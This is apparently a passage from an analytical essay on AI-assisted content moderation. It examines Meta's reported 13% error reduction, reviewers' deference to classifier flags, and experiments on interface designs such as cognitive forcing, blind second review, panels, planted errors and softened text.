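Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose 90% of reviewers' errors used to occur in widely spoken languages. A model that makes 20% fewer errors than reviewers did in those languages and 50% more in all others would make 13% fewer overall. Users of the less widely spoken languages would be worse off, and the employees who handle their complaints would see it first. Nobody outside Meta can check whether this has happened without results for each language.

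### What the 13% leaves out

Meta's figures compare language models with human reviewers. They don't show how well people perform when they check a model's decisions.

For example, suppose reviewers working alone misjudge 100 of 1,000 posts and a model misjudges 87, which is 13% fewer. Suppose also that they both misjudge the same 30 posts. The model is then wrong alone on 57 posts and the reviewers are wrong alone on 70. If people review the model's decisions, the result depends on what they do when they disagree with it:

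| What reviewers do when they disagree with the model | Errors in 1,000 posts |
|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 87 |
| Always keep their own answer | 100 |
| Always work out which answer is right | 30 |

Real reviewers would fall somewhere between these cases, or could make more than 100 errors if they followed the model mainly when it was wrong. Removing reviewers who always follow the model would not reduce accuracy, but removing those who can usually tell which answer is right could nearly triple the number of errors, even though the model is more accurate than reviewers working alone.

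The human baseline is also unclear. If Meta's reviewers saw a classifier's flag before making their decisions in the test, some of their 100 errors could have come from deference. The model might then have made fewer errors partly because it did not copy those false flags. If the reviewers worked without flags, the test measured a different job from the one many of them do. The 13% could refer either to the experienced reviewers Meta uses to test new models or to reviewers in general.

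Meta also trained the models partly on people's decisions in appeals, according to heise online. In the example of 100,000 removals, if reviewers upheld half of the appealed errors, they would add 500 harmless posts to the training data as confirmed violations. A later test that used similar decisions as its answer key would count the model as correct when it repeated the reviewers' mistakes.

In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and other members of the Oversight Board welcomed the possible gains but called on Meta to audit the models' actual performance regularly, publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones, and accept independent oversight. Those results would help settle the dispute over wrongful removals, but measuring deference would still require comparing reviewers who see classifier flags with reviewers who don't.

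## Interface changes that help or hinder the catching of errors

Platforms that keep human reviewers can change what reviewers see, the order in which they see it, and how much work each answer takes. Most experiments on such changes used crowdworkers on tasks other than moderation. A change can prevent one kind of mistake while causing another, so a useful test has to include both right and wrong flags.

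### Deciding before the machine's answer appears

Moderators usually see a flag before they have formed a view of the post. A platform could instead show the post alone, ask for a verdict, and then reveal the classifier's label and let the moderator reconsider. It could also delay the label, or show it only on request. Researchers call these techniques cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt quick, habitual judgment. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

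Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three designs with 199 online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each photograph of a meal, the workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the correct ingredient for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it overlooked the starchy ingredient and proposed replacing something else, a mistake workers could catch by looking carefully at the photograph.

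Some workers had no AI help. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The rest decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or pressed a button to see it. The results for picking the ingredient were:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
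| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But unaided workers got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered only a little under half of the accuracy lost when workers used the AI.

It also left overall accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that people gained on wrong suggestions and lost on right ones. If *q* is the share of suggestions that are right, then

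overall accuracy = *q* × accuracy when the AI is right + (1 − *q*) × accuracy when it is wrong.

With *q* at 75%, the table implies that workers who saw the suggestion at once were correct on about 72% of the meals the AI got right, against about 67% in the forcing designs. That five-point loss comes from rounded averages and may be due to chance. If it is real, and if people behave the same way whatever the machine's accuracy, forcing raises accuracy only when the machine is right less than about 79% of the time. It would add about nine points with a classifier at 40% precision and subtract nearly four with one at 95%.

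The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in accuracy in the experiment, but they would take very different amounts of time in moderation. Snapchat's moderators took about four hours to review a block of 800 posts. If they had to wait 30 seconds for every label, the same block would take at least six hours and 40 minutes.

Having moderators decide before they see the classifier's label takes less work, especially if the interface shows a post again only when the moderator and the label disagree. It also gives the platform the record of unaided judgments it needs to measure deference. But a post's presence in the queue would still hint at a violation unless the platform mixed in unflagged posts.

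Moderators' preferences may not predict which design helps them catch errors. Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones, but no more mentally demanding. Those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking depends on which part of the task is measured. When the AI was wrong, these people improved from 2% to 11% correct on the full answer (ingredient and replacement), while the others' rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. On the ingredient alone, which is closer to confirming or rejecting a flag, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% for the others.

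### More time with the answer in view

A platform could also leave the label on screen and give moderators longer to think. If people stop adjusting away from an anchor because adjusting takes effort, more time should help them adjust further. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* with 47 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers used ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, to predict whether the student would pass or fail a class.

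Workers first practised on 15 students' cases and learned the correct answer each time. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose the practice cases to match that figure. In each of the 36 test cases, workers saw the AI's prediction from the start, had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and could not move on early. For eight students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction.

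Workers rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The fitted trend rises about 15 points over those 15 seconds (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 27), so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The AI's own mistakes are more worrying. Of the 36 predictions shown in the test, 21 (58.3%) were right. All eight reversed predictions were wrong, so the AI must have made seven errors in the other 28. Workers disagreed with only about 10% of those 28 predictions, however long they had, so they could have caught at most about 40% of the seven errors. Rastogi and colleagues infer that workers knew no more than the AI about these students. More time seems to help people reject a wrong answer when they already know enough to see that it is wrong. A moderator who doesn't recognise a reclaimed slur will not recognise it after another 15 seconds unless they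 use the time to look it up.

The experiment also had no group that worked without predictions, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra time alone. People may judge students better in 25 seconds than in 10 whether or not they see a prediction.

In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, average times were nearly the same for right and wrong answers, but after adjustment for workers' other characteristics, those who took longer on the task were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong readings, though they also changed more right ones. Workers set their own pace, so the slower ones may just have been more careful people. Workers also sped up, from an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables to 48 on the rest, and a moderator's shift is far longer than ten tables.

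Since no platform can give every post more time, Rastogi and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed amount. Their rule gives doubtful cases as much time as possible and confident cases the minimum:

share of doubtful cases × long time + share of confident cases × short time = average time available.

A second experiment gave workers 25 seconds for each prediction the AI was unsure of and 10 seconds for each confident one. Overall accuracy was roughly the same as under other ways of dividing the time. When workers also saw information about the AI's confidence, this division of time helped them reject wrong, low-confidence predictions. Moderators with an average of 16 seconds per flag could use the same times if 40% of flags were doubtful.

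The rule gives people the least time to check the machine's confident mistakes, which they may be most inclined to believe. The researchers advise keeping a minimum time for human oversight in case the machine's confidence is badly calibrated. Ten seconds may be too short for a moderator to review a reclaimed slur that a classifier has confidently flagged.

### The effort of accepting and rejecting

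If accepting a flag takes one second and rejecting it takes 15, a moderator who reviews 200 false flags in a shift saves about 47 minutes by accepting them all. A productivity target based on the number of finished reviews would then penalise a moderator who rejects them.

The obvious remedy is to make rejecting a flag as quick as accepting it, and to ask for the correct label later or only on a sample of posts. Beck's crowdworkers rejected fewer readings, both correct and incorrect, when they had to type in corrections. This suggests that making rejection quicker would probably catch more false flags but also put more real violations back online. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the classifier's precision and on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

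A platform could instead make flags harder to accept, for example by requiring a reason. With 1,000 flags at 95% precision, a reason that takes ten seconds to write would add more than two and a half hours of work on correct flags to catch at most 50 false ones. Requiring a reason would make more sense for a small group of flags that the platform knows are unreliable. There is also little evidence that writing a reason makes people reconsider. Sekwenz and colleagues required one from everyone, so their experiment cannot show whether people would have followed wrong suggestions more often without it.

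A lighter requirement is enforced viewing, where moderators must play the flagged part of a video before they can accept the flag. If a classifier flags 20 seconds of a ten-minute video, the software could disable the accept button until the moderator has played those 20 seconds. This would prevent moderators from accepting a flag without looking, and would add at most 20 seconds to the review. It would not help them find violations elsewhere in the video, and could make those easier to miss if moderators came to treat the required part as the whole job. One way to test for this would be to also require them to watch a short, randomly chosen unflagged stretch. No known experiment has tested whether enforced viewing helps moderators reject false flags.

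Batching makes flags easier to accept. The tool groups posts that the classifier rates as similar, and one action labels the whole group. If errors were spread at random, about 40% of ten-flag batches would contain at least one false flag at 95% classifier precision, and 65% would at 90% precision. A moderator who checks two or three posts before accepting the batch would miss many of those errors.

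Grouping similar images for review could help moderators catch repeated classifier errors. A classifier that wrongly flags one breast-cancer photograph will probably wrongly flag others. A moderator who sees ten of them together could notice the pattern and reject all ten flags at once, which would be harder if the photographs arrived one at a time over a week. But a moderator who wrongly accepts the flags could remove all ten harmless photographs in one action. Because each batch decision affects many posts, a test of batching should measure wrong labels per post as well as time saved.

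### A second reviewer who does not know the source

A second reviewer who knows what the classifier or a colleague decided can defer to that decision. This may have happened when a moderator upheld the removal of the wampum-belt post on appeal. Blind review hides where each answer came from.

Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026), in *When Hate Meets Facts*, used such a design to label 1,615 claims from posts on a white-supremacist forum, about half of them hateful. The labels did not concern rule-breaking. They recorded whether each claim was a factual statement worth checking, an unimportant factual statement or no factual statement at all. The process had these steps:

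1. An expert and a language model labelled every claim separately. The model did so three times, and its most common answer counted.
2. If the two agreed, their label stood.
3. If they disagreed, or if the model gave three different answers, a second expert acted as judge. The judge saw both labels in random order without knowing which came from the model, and could choose a third.

The judge had to settle 754 claims (47%), and sided with the human in 78% of them and with the model in 18%. So the judge did not favour the model's labels, but the model was also often wrong by the experts' standard. The experiment can't show how much difference the blinding made, because no group of judges saw the same labels with their sources marked.

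Ocampo and colleagues compared the final labels with those of an all-human process and found close agreement, with a kappa of 0.80. Some of that agreement came from the study's design, because the first expert's original labels also served as one of the three votes in the all-human process. In the blind process, those same labels were kept in about 90% of the final results, either because the model agreed or because the judge preferred them. Comparing the results with labels from a new group of annotators would have been a more demanding test.

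The design needed 2,369 human judgments, less than half of the 4,918 in the all-human process but 47% more than a single review of every claim. It also leaves unchecked any mistake that the first expert and the model share. That risk would be greater on a platform that shows the first moderator the flag before they decide, because they would sometimes agree out of deference. For the design to work in moderation, the first reviewer must also decide without seeing the flag.

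Two independent moderators will often disagree. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which moderators re-judged old comments from large Reddit communities and differed from the original outcomes in 26% and 28% of cases. Blind second reviews are therefore likely to produce many disagreements that have nothing to do with a classifier.

### Panels for disputed cases

Koshy and colleagues built Venire to deal with disagreements among Reddit moderators. A model trained on past decisions predicts how each moderator on a team would judge a new comment. If the predictions are split, Venire recommends a panel. The comment then stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and none of them can see how the others voted before casting their own vote.

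The researchers simulated several ways of choosing cases for panels of up to three people and measured how often the outcome matched the majority of everyone who had rated the comment. Choosing the comments with the most predicted disagreement did not improve this measure, because a small panel is only slightly more likely than a single moderator to match the majority when opinion is closely split. If 60% of a team would remove a comment, a single moderator gives the majority's answer 60% of the time and a panel of three gives it 65%.

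A rule that waited for the first moderator's decision worked better:

priority for a panel = |first decision − predicted share who would remove|,

where the first decision is 1 for removing the comment and 0 for keeping it. If a moderator removes a comment that the model thinks only 15% of the team would remove, the priority is 0.85. The model acts here as a check on a judgment already made, much as it does when a moderator decides before seeing a label.

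On a public set of comments rated for toxicity, sending just over 30% of cases to panels produced decisions that matched the majority nearly as often as sending every case. On a smaller and more realistic set, where crowdworkers applied a Reddit rule against rudeness, about 60% of cases had to go to panels to achieve this. Each panel adds one or two reviews, so the workload would rise by 30–60% for the first set and 60–120% for the second. Moderators also worried about delay, and one pointed out that a verdict that takes three days may come too late to matter.

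These simulations measured consistency, not whether moderators catch a classifier's errors. If most moderators would accept a plausible false flag, the moderator who correctly rejects it is the one whose decision goes to a panel. The panel will probably accept the flag, and that counts as a success under the rule. Venire is therefore better suited to catching one person's unusual mistakes than mistakes a whole team shares, which it is likely to miss.

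Six Reddit moderators then tried the tool for about 20 minutes each, playing new members of another community's team. Three said that the predictions did not sway their view of whether to remove a comment, and two tried to decide before looking at them. But one said that when they were unsure about a comment and the model seemed certain, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts". The model was right about 75% of the comments in that test. Four moderators also took the model's agreement with them as a reason not to start a panel.

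Koshy and colleagues think moderators generally kept their own judgment, but acknowledge that people may not notice when they are biased. Their tool hides panel members' votes from one another but lets them all open the same predictions, so three reviewers who look at the predictions before voting are not independent. Hiding the predictions until each person has voted would fix this with almost no downside.

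### Planted errors and feedback

Researchers measure deference by deliberately showing people wrong machine outputs. A platform could do the same in its live queue and then tell moderators how they did. Airport security already does something similar, using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice.

The evidence that feedback helps people catch errors is indirect. Early errors did not make workers in Beck's experiment more careful, but nobody told them about those errors. In an experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, about half of the crowdworkers who received feedback learned where an AI system failed. Neither experiment involved moderation or tested occasional planted errors over months of work.

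Planting false flags also makes errors less rare. Among 1,000 flags at 95% precision, 50 are false. Adding 50 planted ones increases the work by 5% and nearly doubles the share of false flags, from 5% to 9.5%. Moderators then get more practice rejecting flags and have less reason to assume that the next one is right.

Planted errors may also make moderators too suspicious. Suppose they raise the share of real false flags that moderators reject from 50% to 70%, but also raise the share of correct flags they reject from 2% to 4%. In the original 1,000 flags, moderators would catch ten more false flags and wrongly dismiss 19 more correct ones. Rastogi and colleagues limited the number of reversed predictions in their experiment because workers who saw too many obvious errors might stop trusting the AI altogether. A platform should therefore also plant clear violations with correct flags, and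 give feedback on both.

The planted posts also have to resemble the mistakes that moderators miss. Beck's workers mostly missed mistakes that they could catch only by knowing the rules. A good source would be falsely flagged posts where one moderator accepted the flag, but several experts who reviewed the post without seeing the flag later found no violation. To test for omissions, a platform could plant a video with an unflagged violation some way after the flagged scene.

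Scores from planted errors are more precise for teams than for individuals. A moderator who rejects 14 of 20 planted false flags could have a true rejection rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. For a team that rejects 140 of 200, the range is about 63% to 76%. Ranking individual moderators on a week's results would mostly reflect luck.

As an easier check, Beck and colleagues propose looking for people who accept or reject every suggestion. This would identify the most careless reviewers, but a careful moderator also accepts nearly every flag from a very precise classifier.

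Some moderators want feedback on decisions. In interviews for Venire, one Reddit moderator described auditing new colleagues' decisions as "a bit of a slog", and others liked the idea that a panel would catch a newcomer's mistakes. The finished tool let moderators look up the outcomes of cases they had voted on. Nobody measured whether this improved their later decisions.

### Softening the text

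Some interface changes protect moderators from distressing content but could also hide violations. In earlier studies, blurring images or turning them grey reduced moderators' distress without making them less accurate. *HateBuffer* applied the idea to text. In the study, 80 people, 11 of whom had moderated an online community, chose whether to delete or keep 100 Korean news comments, half of which were hateful.

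One group saw the original text with the target and the offensive words marked. A second saw the target covered by a grey block. A third saw milder wording in place of the insults, such as "embarrassing moment" for a country's "downfall". The last group saw both the grey block and the milder wording, and could click to reveal the original words. The table includes the share of harmless comments that each group deleted, which can be calculated from its accuracy and recall because exactly half of the comments were hateful.

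| Version | Accuracy | Recall | Harmless comments deleted | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 79% | 62% | about 4% | 18.1 |
| Target covered | 75% | 54% | about 4% | 18.1 |
| Insults softened | 80% | 67% | about 7% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | 79% | 71% | about 13% | 25.2 |

The researchers report that accuracy did not fall and that recall rose slightly in the last two groups, though the differences in recall were not significant (*p* = 0.173). In the last group, recall rose by nine points, but wrongful deletions also rose by about nine points, so these participants deleted more hateful and harmless comments alike and were no better at telling them apart.

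The result also does not prove that altered text is safe. Each group had only 20 people, whose recall varied widely, so the study could easily have missed a real drop of 15 points. Covering the target lowered recall by eight points, which makes sense because whether a comment is hate speech often depends on whom it attacks.

The participants had no classifier errors to catch because the marked words came from people's labels. The researchers had also marked similar words in harmless comments so that the marks would not reveal which comments were harmful. On a live platform, a model would choose which words to soften, and it could tone down a threat or leave a slur untouched. The option to reveal the original is therefore important, and 85% of those who had it said it helped them moderate.

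Participants took about 40% longer when comments were softened. They also rated the hateful comments as less severe, which could distort decisions on a platform that uses severity to set penalties. Three-quarters of the people who saw softened insults felt that the softening protected them, but they ended the task with as much fatigue and negative emotion as everyone else. Some participants said that paraphrasing led them to consider a comment's overall meaning instead of single words. If so, altered text might work partly like cognitive forcing, by slowing people down and removing an easy cue.

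### The changes compared

| Change | Error it targets | Evidence | Cost | Working moderators in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first, wait for the answer or ask for it | Accepting a wrong answer | Buçinca and colleagues: people followed 48% of wrong answers, against 64% | A second decision, or up to 30 seconds per item | No |
| More time with the answer in view | Accepting a wrong answer | Rastogi and colleagues: people rejected 67% of reversed predictions, against 48% | 15 seconds more per item | No |
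| Quicker rejection | Accepting to save effort | Beck and colleagues: people rejected less when they had to type a correction | More correct flags rejected | No |
| Required reason | Accepting without thought | No comparison with a form that asks for none | Writing time on every correct flag | No |
| Enforced viewing | Accepting without looking | No known test | Up to the length of the flagged part | No known test |
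| Batching | None; it saves time | Calculation only | One mistake affects many posts | No test described here |
| Blind second review | Deferring to a known source | Ocampo and colleagues: the judge chose the human label in 78% of disputes, with no unblinded comparison | A second review for 47% of items | No |
| Panel review | One moderator's unusual decision | Koshy and colleagues: more consistent outcomes in simulations | 30–120% more reviews, and delay | Six volunteers, without a count of errors caught |
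| Planted errors with feedback | False acceptance and omission | Indirect, from crowdworkers | About 5% more items in the example | No known test |
| Softened text | Harm to the moderator | *HateBuffer*: no significant change in accuracy or recall | About 40% more time | 11 of 80 had moderated |
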